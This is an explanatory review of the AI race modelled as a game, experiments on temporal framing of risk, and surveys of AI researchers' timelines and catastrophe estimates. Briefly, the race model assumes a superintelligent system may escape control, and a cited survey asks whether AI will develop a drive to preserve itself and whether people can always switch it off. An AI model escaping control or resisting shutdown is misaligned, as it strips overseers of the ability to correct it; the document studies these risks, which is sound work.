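*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, analyses the argument as a game in which each of two sides either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, nothing changes, and both get a payoff of zero. If only one builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The system has the same probability *q* of escaping control whichever side builds it first, and its escape is equally bad for both.

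Suppose winning safely is worth 10, losing to a rival who builds safely is worth −10, and catastrophe is worth −90. A side that builds alone then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q*. The table gives one side's expected payoff for two values of *q*.

| What the two sides do | Payoff if the risk is 5% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the rival pauses | +5 | −10 |
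| This side pauses, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

When the risk is 5%, each side does better by building, whether its rival pauses (+5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides build, although both would be better off if both paused. An agreement to pause would need enforcement, because each side could gain by breaking it.

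When the risk is 20%, a side does better to pause if it expects its rival to pause, since building alone now has an expected payoff of −10. It still does better to build if it expects the rival to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they doubt one another. An agreement could hold without punishment, as long as each side could verify that the other was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states in *The Manhattan Trap*, describing the race as a "trust dilemma" in which cooperation is the sound strategy.

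The change comes where building alone is worth nothing, which is at

q = W / (W + D)

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad catastrophe would be. With the numbers above, this is 10 / 100, or 10%. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. It would be 50% if the two were equally large, and for some individuals they might be. One commenter on the post pointed out that an ageing decision-maker may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

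The usual race argument, that building is best whatever the rival does, is awkward for some believers in the risk because it fits people who think the risk is low. A researcher who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks catastrophe would be far worse than victory would be good, should see the race as a problem of trust and strongly want an agreement. But both sides have to see the danger, because a rival that puts the risk at 2% will prefer to build even if the other side pauses. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected more bluntly, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

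In this model, if one side pauses and its rival builds anyway, the risk stays at 5% or 20% and the side that paused loses the race. But the model assumes that haste doesn't affect the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for caution and makes opponents more likely to race as well, in which case even a lone pause could make everyone a little safer. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to less safe play, so a side that pauses and loses its lead could become more reckless later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a leader, who has room to pause, and a laggard, who is tempted to cut corners.

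A recent estimate suggests that modest restraint by one company achieves little. After Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled such a delay and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would do more, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks if the practice continued throughout. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement.

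### A convenient argument

The players in the table are companies or countries, not individual researchers. If one engineer leaves, the company hires another, and the race goes on much as before, so little is lost when the engineer leaves to work on safety. "Others will build it anyway" may be a reason not to feel guilty about staying, but to have a reason to stay, the engineer must also believe that their own company would handle the technology better than its rivals, and that their work improves the company's chances in the race.

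Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that people can race even when there is nothing worth winning. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This isn't wise just because other cities are doing it. She adds that people use the race story to justify serious harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination because everyone assumes that the rivals will never stop. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it. But he warns that people can use this justification badly, for example when they mainly want "to be part of the action".

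Researchers who say that competition keeps them from slowing down have a convenient argument, but it can still be correct. One test of whether they mean it is whether they try to end the race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The number of signatories later reached 1,386, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). People who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for its removal. But signing takes little effort, and the statement asks for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told followers that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do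 the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Shorter timelines should make researchers more willing to switch whether they are waiting for good reasons or responding less to risks that seem distant. To separate these explanations, a study could vary how useful the work would be while holding the date fixed. Researchers who all expect HLMI in 2050 could read about two safety projects, one that applies only to current models and one that would help with almost any future system. If they prefer the second project, and changing their timelines affects their interest only in the first, they are reasoning much as Ord recommends. If a distant date makes them less interested in both, usefulness alone can't explain their response. Psychological distance or discounting could also be responsible.

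If incentives keep researchers at their current work, better terms should lead more of them to move into safety, even if the risk is no closer and safety work is no more useful. A foundation could test this by offering a random half of interested researchers a safety post with the same salary, security and prestige as their present job, and offering the other half the same post on ordinary terms. If many more of the first group accepted, the obstacle would be what researchers personally give up by moving. This wouldn't show that incentives had distorted their judgment, since people with accurate beliefs can still respond to pay. To detect distortion, the foundation would also have to ask both groups, before and after the offer, how likely catastrophe is and how much one person can do about it, because the answers should not depend on salary.

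Comparing company researchers with academics can't replace such experiments, because the two groups differ at once in pay, colleagues, timelines and access to advanced systems. Following the same people as one of these things changes would be more informative. Researchers who have just become able to sell their shares, for instance, have the same timelines and skills as they did a month before, but need the job much less. If they often left for safety work, money had probably kept them in their jobs. If they stayed and kept training larger models, they might like the work, believe in the company or accept the race argument, and an interviewer could ask which agreement between companies would persuade them to stop.

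## Does presenting a danger as near in time raise concern or action?

Temporal framing means presenting the same danger as nearer or further in time, or over a shorter or longer period. If people fail to act because a danger seems far off, making it seem near should worry them more and lead them to do more about it. Psychologists have tested this mostly on students and members of the public, using health risks and climate change. A few recent experiments concern AI.

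### Every day and every year

In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) gave students articles saying that a health hazard affects "a significant number of people" either every day or every year. Both phrases refer to the present, but Chandran and Menon expected "every day" to make the danger feel closer and more concrete. In one experiment, 46 students read about mononucleosis (glandular fever), and in another, 64 read about radiation from mobile phones. Both groups estimated the risk to themselves and to others on a scale from 0 to 100.

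| Whose risk | Mononucleosis, "every day" | Mononucleosis, "every year" | Phone radiation, "every day" | Phone radiation, "every year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 22 | 5 | 68 | 26 |
| Their best friend's | 24 | 5 | 70 | 38 |
| The average undergraduate's | 26 | 21 | 72 | 45 |

Changing one word more than quadrupled students' estimates of their own risk of mononucleosis, and more than doubled their estimates for phone radiation.

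A third experiment, with 153 students, used articles about heart disease and added a comparison that more closely resembles a change in AI timelines. Some articles said that people would succumb to the disease tomorrow, and others said a year from now. Students who read "tomorrow" put their own lifetime risk at 48 on average, compared with 37 for "a year from now". The averages were 56 for "every day" and 42 for "every year". The nearer versions also made students more anxious and somewhat more inclined to take precautions, such as seeing a doctor. When the articles described people averting heart disease instead of succumbing to it, the nearer versions lowered students' estimates of their own risk.

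These results are hard to interpret because "a significant number" of people is vague. If the same number fall ill every day rather than every year, 365 times as many fall ill in a year. When Chandran and Menon asked students what they took the phrase to mean, those who read "every day" inferred that a larger share of people was at risk. These students may have given higher estimates because the disease sounded more common, not because it felt closer. This would also explain the reversal, since a disease that more people avoid is less threatening.

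The mononucleosis results don't quite fit this explanation. A more common disease should raise everybody's risk, but estimates for the average undergraduate hardly changed. The comparison between "tomorrow" and "a year from now" also avoids most of the problem, but only about 19 students read each version. Chandran and Menon mention two further experiments in which they gave equivalent numbers and got the same result, but they don't report the figures.

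Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, also used numbers and found the opposite. Their 48 students rated eleven causes of death twice, a week apart, once with deaths per day and once with deaths per year. Cancer, for example, killed 100 Australians a day or 36,500 a year. All eleven causes seemed riskier in the yearly version, with an average rating of 14.5 out of 25, compared with 13.2 in the daily version. The students seem to have reacted to the larger number without fully accounting for the longer period. Bonner and Newell asked about the risk to the average Australian, so "every day" might still make people feel more at risk themselves. But a campaigner who gave daily deaths instead of annual deaths could easily make a danger seem smaller.

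### The combined evidence on health

In *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention* (2022), Huang and Xu combined the results of many experiments with messages that stressed either the near or the distant consequences of a behaviour, such as smoking. Messages about near consequences were slightly more persuasive overall. Assuming groups of equal size, the reported correlations convert to a Cohen's d of about 0.20 for how risky people thought the behaviour was and about 0.14 for what they intended to do. There was no effect on attitudes or on what people did.

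*Persuasive effects of temporal framing in health messaging* (Wang, Thier and colleagues, 2023), a separate meta-analysis of 22 studies with 4,998 people, found the same pattern. Messages about the present changed intentions more than messages about the future, but the differences in attitudes and behaviour were not statistically significant. The two meta-analyses probably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

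An effect of 0.14 is small but might still matter. A shift of that size would raise the share of Vael Gates's interviewees willing to work on AI risk from 29% to about 34%. But the effect is on what people say they will do, and neither meta-analysis found a corresponding change in behaviour.

Better-controlled experiments can find even less. In *The impact of temporal framing of breast cancer risk on perceptions*, Stoffel, Natale and von Wagner (2025) tested 1,052 women in England aged 40 to 50. Half read that 1 in 69 women are diagnosed with breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 50, and half read that 1 in 29 are diagnosed between 60 and 70. The women who read about the earlier risk felt it was closer in time, but they did not consider breast cancer more serious or intend to check their breasts more often. When offered information about self-checks, 60% of them chose to read it, compared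 with 61% of the others.

Because the figures were accurate, the nearer risk was less than half as likely as the later one. A woman who considered only the odds should have been more concerned by the later risk, so nearness may have made up for the lower probability. The experiment therefore shows only that any effect of nearness was too small to outweigh the difference in odds, not that nearness has no effect.

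### Climate change

Making climate change seem closer doesn't reliably make people do more about it, according to a review of the evidence, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023). Campaigners have tried this for years, on the assumption that people do little because they think climate change will affect other places in the far future. The review found little support for that assumption. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby, and people who see it as more distant don't always do less about it.

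Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, studied how distant people feel from climate change and what happens when someone tries to change that feeling. They first surveyed two groups of a little over 200 Australians. In the first survey, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make sacrifices for the environment. In the second, felt distance was so closely tied to scepticism about climate change (correlation 0.74) that it no longer predicted personal behaviour once the analysis accounted for scepticism and other factors.

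The team then ran an experiment with 319 students in Perth in 2015. Most of them watched a video map of declining rainfall in the region. Every version showed the same decline but dated it differently, with severe drought arriving in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student had ten $1 coins and could privately give any of them to a local conservation charity.

The students gave $6.03 on average, and the date made no significant difference. If anything, those shown the drought arriving in 2014 gave less, perhaps because they were already living with it and judged it less harmful. The date also didn't change how distant climate change felt to the students or how abstractly they thought. The second result is in line with the multi-lab replication by Calderon and colleagues. But students who felt closer to climate change gave more, whichever video they had watched (the correlation between felt distance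 and donations was −0.22).

The same contrast appears across the field. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered meta-analyses, one of surveys and one of experiments. In 40 survey studies with 36,305 people, those who felt more distant from climate change did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. In 34 experiments with 57,855 people, attempts to reduce that distance had an effect of 0.03 (d of about 0.06). Checks for publication bias supported both results.

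### Why surveys find more than experiments

Seeing climate change as distant may not cause inaction. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that people who don't want to make sacrifices may persuade themselves that climate change is distant, in which case inaction causes the feeling of distance. Scepticism could also cause both, since someone who doubts that climate change is real is unlikely to see it as close and has little reason to act. If either explanation is right, telling people that climate change is near won't lead them to act.

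The experiments may also have failed to make climate change feel much closer. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *‘Going the distance’?*, point out that this happens often, and Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire*, found that people's feelings of distance responded inconsistently to attempts to reduce them. Suppose that the whole correlation in the surveys is causal, so that making climate change feel one standard deviation closer would increase action by 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment that made it feel only a quarter of a standard deviation closer would then increase action by

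0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06

standard deviations, which is what the experiments found on average. The small experimental effect is therefore compatible with felt distance being an important cause of inaction. But it is bad news for anyone who hopes to change behaviour with a message. Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when experimenters changed several kinds of distance at once, and think the effect on personal intentions could exceed a correlation of 0.10 (a d of about 0.2) under the best conditions.

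Surveys and experiments may also measure different things. In *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) examined 84 studies and noticed that surveys treat distance as a fairly stable belief, while experiments treat it as a temporary state that can change within a single session. Someone who has believed for ten years that climate change is near has had many more chances to act on that belief than a student who has just watched a video.

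An AI researcher's timeline is more like a stable belief, so surveys may be the better guide to its effects, but they can't show whether timelines influence concern and action or the reverse.

Construal-level theory predicts only that nearness will change what people base their decisions on, as it did in the climate experiments by Brügger and colleagues. It doesn't predict that people will do more. A message that presents a danger as near could therefore make some people more willing to act and others less, and have no effect on average.

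These climate change results might understate the effect of presenting an AI catastrophe as near. Most people already think climate change is here, so experimenters can't make it seem much closer. They could make an AI catastrophe seem much closer to someone who expects high-level machine intelligence in 2047.

### Near dates for AI

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, directly tested how AI timelines affect worry about jobs, rather than about catastrophe. In their March 2024 experiment with 2,440 US adults, three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to replace human workers in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. Each group saw a different year for this change, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no timeline.

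In Menon and Zhang's study, shorter timelines did not generally make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. The three groups that had read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but their views on policy were no different. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from UC Merced, Menon's university.

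The 2060 result is easy to overstate. An effect that was significant for 2060 but not for 2026 doesn't show that the two dates differed significantly. With three groups each compared with the control group, the chance that at least one would cross the usual threshold by luck is more than one in ten. The result is also odd if people were thinking of their own jobs, because somebody who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060.

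The lack of an effect from nearer dates is more informative. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations 80% of the time. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Huang and Xu found for perceived risk (0.20), but it could have missed a smaller one.

### Making a danger personal

Things other than a date can also make a danger feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people imagine how a danger would affect their own lives. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and the system began a story about them. They then continued the story for about six minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. Neither of the two experiments concerned AI risk. In one, with 1,007 people, the story was about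 cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these people with others who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with others who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

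| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

These changes in felt closeness are far larger than those a date on a video produced, so it is possible to make a remote danger feel close. But the same increase in closeness went with a large change in policy views on satellites and a small one on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also used different policy questions in the two experiments, which makes the comparison less exact.

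The experiments cannot show that closeness caused the change in views either. A person who spends six minutes writing about a satellite attack also learns what satellites do, which could change their views by itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated how much of the effect passed through closeness, but acknowledge that they did not assign closeness at random, so something else could have affected both closeness and views. They also measured opinions rather than behaviour, and someone could say that the government should spend more on satellite security and never think about it again.

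### Extinction compared with nearer harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, compared messages about human extinction with messages about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines.

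The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. This is some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for worry, at least when both dangers come from the same technology.

Even so, participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, and that both would have about the same impact if they happened. If people see little difference between widespread misinformation and the end of humanity, distance in time is probably not why extinction doesn't concern them more. But the impact ratings may be similar only because of the ten-point scale, since anyone who gives misinformation a nine can give extinction only one point more.

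In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people to find those most likely to get people politically involved. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience.

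The test doesn't isolate the effect of time. Jobs and children are nearer concerns than extinction, but they are also more familiar and less frightening, and it is easier to imagine what a government might do about them. Menon and Zhang's results suggest that time is not the main difference, because an earlier date for job losses didn't make people more worried about them.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion about nuclear war. They argue that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience, because many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe, and moving its expected date from 2060 to 2030 would not change that.

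### Do people believe the near dates?

In March 2024, many Americans may not have believed that AI could replace nurses by 2026. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast worried people more because it seemed more credible. Their other results support this, since reading a forecast did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when jobs would disappear. The experiment therefore does not show how people would react to an early date if they believed it.

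A made-up example shows how disbelief could hide a real effect of nearness. Suppose that a forecast for 2026 would raise worry by 0.30 standard deviations in anyone who believed it, and a forecast for 2060 by only half as much. If 20% of people believe the early date and 60% believe the late one, the average effects are

2026: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

2060: 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09

The later date has the larger effect on average, although nearness doubles the worry of everyone who is convinced.

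Research on climate change offers a parallel. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* found that American conservatives supported climate policy more when they read that New York could become unliveable by 2066 than when the date was 2020 or 2047. They may have found the later date less alarmist. A danger can also be more realistic at a later date. In *Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks*, people who imagined themselves at 70 rated their risk of age-related diseases higher than did people who imagined their lives a year ahead.

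But disbelief can't explain all of the disappointing results. The women in the breast cancer experiment read official statistics and accepted that the earlier risk was closer, yet did no more about it. The students in Perth who saw drought arrive in 2014 were viewing a record of past rainfall, not a forecast they could dismiss.

One way around the problem is to change how near a date feels without changing the date itself. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment from 2010 in which people marked the year 2020 on a line. When the line ended in 2085, 2020 was close to the start and felt nearer than when the line ended in 2025. People who felt closer to 2020 had stronger intentions to protect the environment and reported doing more to protect it, although the effects were small. This method doesn't require anyone to believe a new forecast, so an experimenter could use it with a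 person's own estimate of when AI will surpass humans.

Another option is to show participants different parts of the same forecast. Half could read that the 2023 author survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and half that it gave a 50% chance by 2047. Both statements would be accurate, but the earlier date would have a lower probability, as in the breast cancer experiment.

### From the public to AI researchers

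Disbelief should matter less for researchers who have shortened their own timelines. Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030 after watching models improve doesn't have to trust another person's forecast. If nearness does raise concern or action, but people's doubts usually hide the effect, these researchers are among the most likely to show it. But a researcher who reads an unfamiliar forecast in a survey may dismiss it even faster than the public does, because they know the arguments against it.

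Familiarity with a subject may also make people harder to influence. In the experiment on science funding, the personalised story increased support for policy by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with the expert's story, among people who knew little about the subject. It had almost no effect on the rest. The pattern was less clear for satellite security, where people with more knowledge also changed their views. But these people were not specialists, and they had spent far less time thinking about satellites than AI researchers have spent thinking about AI. Still, few AI researchers have thought in detail about how a catastrophe would affect their own lives, so their expertise in the technology may not extend to the danger.

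The actions also differ greatly in the effort they require. Telling a survey that the government should fund retraining takes no effort, and reading about self-checks takes very little, but moving into AI safety can take years. Chandran and Menon's phone experiment gives some hope that presenting a danger as near helps with harder steps. Students who read "every year" were more interested in learning about the problem when the article recommended easy precautions, such as using a hands-free device, than when it recommended difficult ones, such as keeping calls short. Among those who read "every day", the difficulty made no difference.

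But only about 16 students read each version of the article, and they rated the "difficult" precautions just 0.6 points harder on a seven-point scale. Their interest in signing up for a newsletter is weak evidence of whether they would have used their phones less, let alone changed careers.

People who already work on AI safety may be a poor guide to how other researchers would react. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work on AI safety themselves, say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act and that this makes them unusual. An average effect close to zero could still hide a similar minority among researchers who have not yet acted, who would change their work if they believed the danger was near.

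Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. Even a weak effect from an early predicted date could add up over several years of grant applications and job offers, but a researcher could also get used to the date and carry on as before.

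## Do researchers judge AI risk differently when the time frame changes?

The best evidence on AI researchers themselves comes from the 2023 author survey. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and only one version had a time limit.

| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Gave at least 10% |
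|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances ever cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% | 51% |

The time limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points. Answers varied so widely that two groups with identical opinions would usually differ a little by chance. The standard error of the gap measures how much:

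√(23² / 1,321 + 22.2² / 655) ≈ 1.1

The gap is just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 3.9 points) and tiny, at about 0.08 standard deviations. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell more clearly, by 6 points (confidence interval about 1 to 11), so the time limit probably lowered some people's answers.

Comparing estimates of AI catastrophe with and without a 100-year limit is a weak test of psychological distance. The question without a limit also covers later catastrophes, so respondents should give the 100-year version a lower probability regardless of how they feel about it. If nearness makes a danger seem more likely, it would raise their answers to the 100-year version, and the two effects could largely cancel out.

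A rough calculation suggests how much the shorter time frame should logically reduce the estimate. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that the survey's pooled forecast gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2110. Suppose that HLMI will arrive eventually, that only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, and that it would do so soon after arriving. About 80% of the total risk then falls within the next century, and the mean should drop from 16.2% to about 13.0%. The actual mean was 1.4 points higher than that. Nearness might explain the difference, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference would also shrink or disappear if respondents thought that weaker AI could cause a catastrophe, or that HLMI might never arrive.

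A 100-year limit excludes more distant catastrophes, but it also doesn't restrict the question to the near future. Someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s will probably imagine the same catastrophe, at the same date, with or without the limit.

Naming a cause changed estimates more than setting a time limit did. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about human inability to control AI, the mean estimate rose by 3.2 points (standard error 1.2), even though the risk from one cause cannot exceed the risk from all causes. The extra detail may have made the danger easier to imagine, which would fit the suggestion that researchers lack a concrete picture of the danger more than a near date for it. However, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is weak support.

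### Why estimated dates depend on the wording

Wording had a much larger effect on researchers' estimates of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second.

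The raw answers show the same conflict. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

The gap between the questions about tasks and occupations is even larger, with a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

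Respondents in both groups were estimating how far away HLMI was, and nobody told them it was near, so these results are not evidence about psychological distance. The difference between fixing the year and fixing the probability also appears with milestones that few people dread, such as a machine that can replace a shop assistant. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2043 when asked about that year, but when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

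The format probably matters because people base their answers on what the question gives them. Someone asked for a number of years may choose a round number such as 20 without thinking about how much longer it could take. Someone asked for the probability within 20 years may think first about everything that could go wrong in that time. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

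The effect isn't universal. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public to forecast when AI will be able to feel and perceive. Their median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two formats.

Other differences might explain the gap between tasks and occupations. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases could have led them to give later dates. If so, concrete thinking made advanced AI seem further away, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make the danger feel close by adding detail.

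Forecasts that shift by 17 or 69 years depending on how the question is worded are not firm beliefs. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". Researchers who have no settled timeline can hardly be failing to act because of one, although a vague sense that HLMI is far off could still have an effect.

These format effects also created an accidental experiment that nobody seems to have analysed. Grace and colleagues assigned each respondent a format at random and kept it the same throughout the survey. If naming an early date makes the danger feel nearer, and nearness raises judged risk, then the people given fixed probabilities, who tended to name earlier dates, should also have given higher estimates of catastrophe. About 2,700 people answered the question on long-run outcomes, enough to detect a difference of 0.11 standard deviations four times out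 of five.

The anonymised data are public, so this would be easy to check. The comparison works only if respondents reached the questions about dates first, and even then a difference would be hard to interpret. Half the respondents would have just typed a series of years and the other half a series of probabilities, which might influence the next probability they typed. Comparing people who answered about tasks with people who answered about occupations would avoid that problem.

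### When the expected date moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, which provides a natural experiment. If AI seems more dangerous when it is closer, their estimates of the risk should have risen as well. The earlier change, from 2061 to 2060, is a useful comparison because the expected date barely moved.

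| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want society to prioritise safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median estimate stayed at 5%. If shorter timelines made researchers more pessimistic, one would expect these figures to rise.

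But the fall appears only in the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. They also gave slightly less to the extremely good outcome, so they seem to have moved towards the middle rather than become more optimistic. The mean answer to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023, while the mean for the version about human inability to control AI fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. The average of these two changes, weighted by precision, is a fall of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. A large rise in judged risk is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, mainly because only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022.

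The two surveys sampled different populations. In 2022, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added three conferences and a journal. This probably made little difference, because in 2023 people who had published at the original two gave almost the same answers as the rest, and their forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months. Completion rates are a greater concern, because 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023.

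A more serious problem is that much else happened in the 14 months between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have changed researchers' views of the risk without affecting their timelines. Using a helpful chatbot every day might have reassured some researchers as much as the earlier date alarmed others. The surveys also reached mostly different people, so they can't show whether the same researchers shortened their timelines and changed their minds about the risk.

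Support for safety research did not follow timelines either. It rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date of HLMI moved by only a year. Because six years had passed, however, HLMI was about seven years closer. Support then rose by only 2 points while the expected date moved by 13 years. The 2-point rise is uncertain by about 6 points either way, but the contrast suggests that something other than timelines increased support before 2022, possibly greater familiarity with the arguments.

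These survey results are consistent with the theory that fear grows as a danger approaches, because people can become more afraid of a danger without thinking it more likely. A researcher might have said 5% in both years and felt much more afraid in 2023. The surveys did not ask respondents how afraid they were.

### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86.

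Academics and safety researchers differed by one standard deviation, but the sample included at most ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

Agreement with the statement is also ambiguous, because the statement combines a belief about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether it deserves worry. A person could disagree because they expect AGI next year, or because they expect it in 2080 and think humanity needs all of that time to prepare. Researchers who are unconcerned for other reasons might agree anyway, because distance is a convenient and respectable objection, much as people who doubt climate change tend to describe it as remote.

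Some respondents who agreed were not dismissing catastrophe altogether. In the same survey, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI, or meant that somebody else should be concerned.

Agreement that AGI is too far away was closely related to other views, but it doesn't seem central to the disagreement. None of the five statements whose answers Field found most strongly connected mentions time. They concern whether AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, whether people can always switch it off, whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself, whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, and whether researchers should be concerned about those risks. Experts tended to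 be unconcerned if they saw AI as a controllable tool and worried if they saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A researcher who is confident that people can switch off a dangerous system has little reason to worry, even if one arrives in 2030.

Unfamiliarity with the subject may contribute to both views. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Russell's point about staying switched on and acquiring resources, and 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

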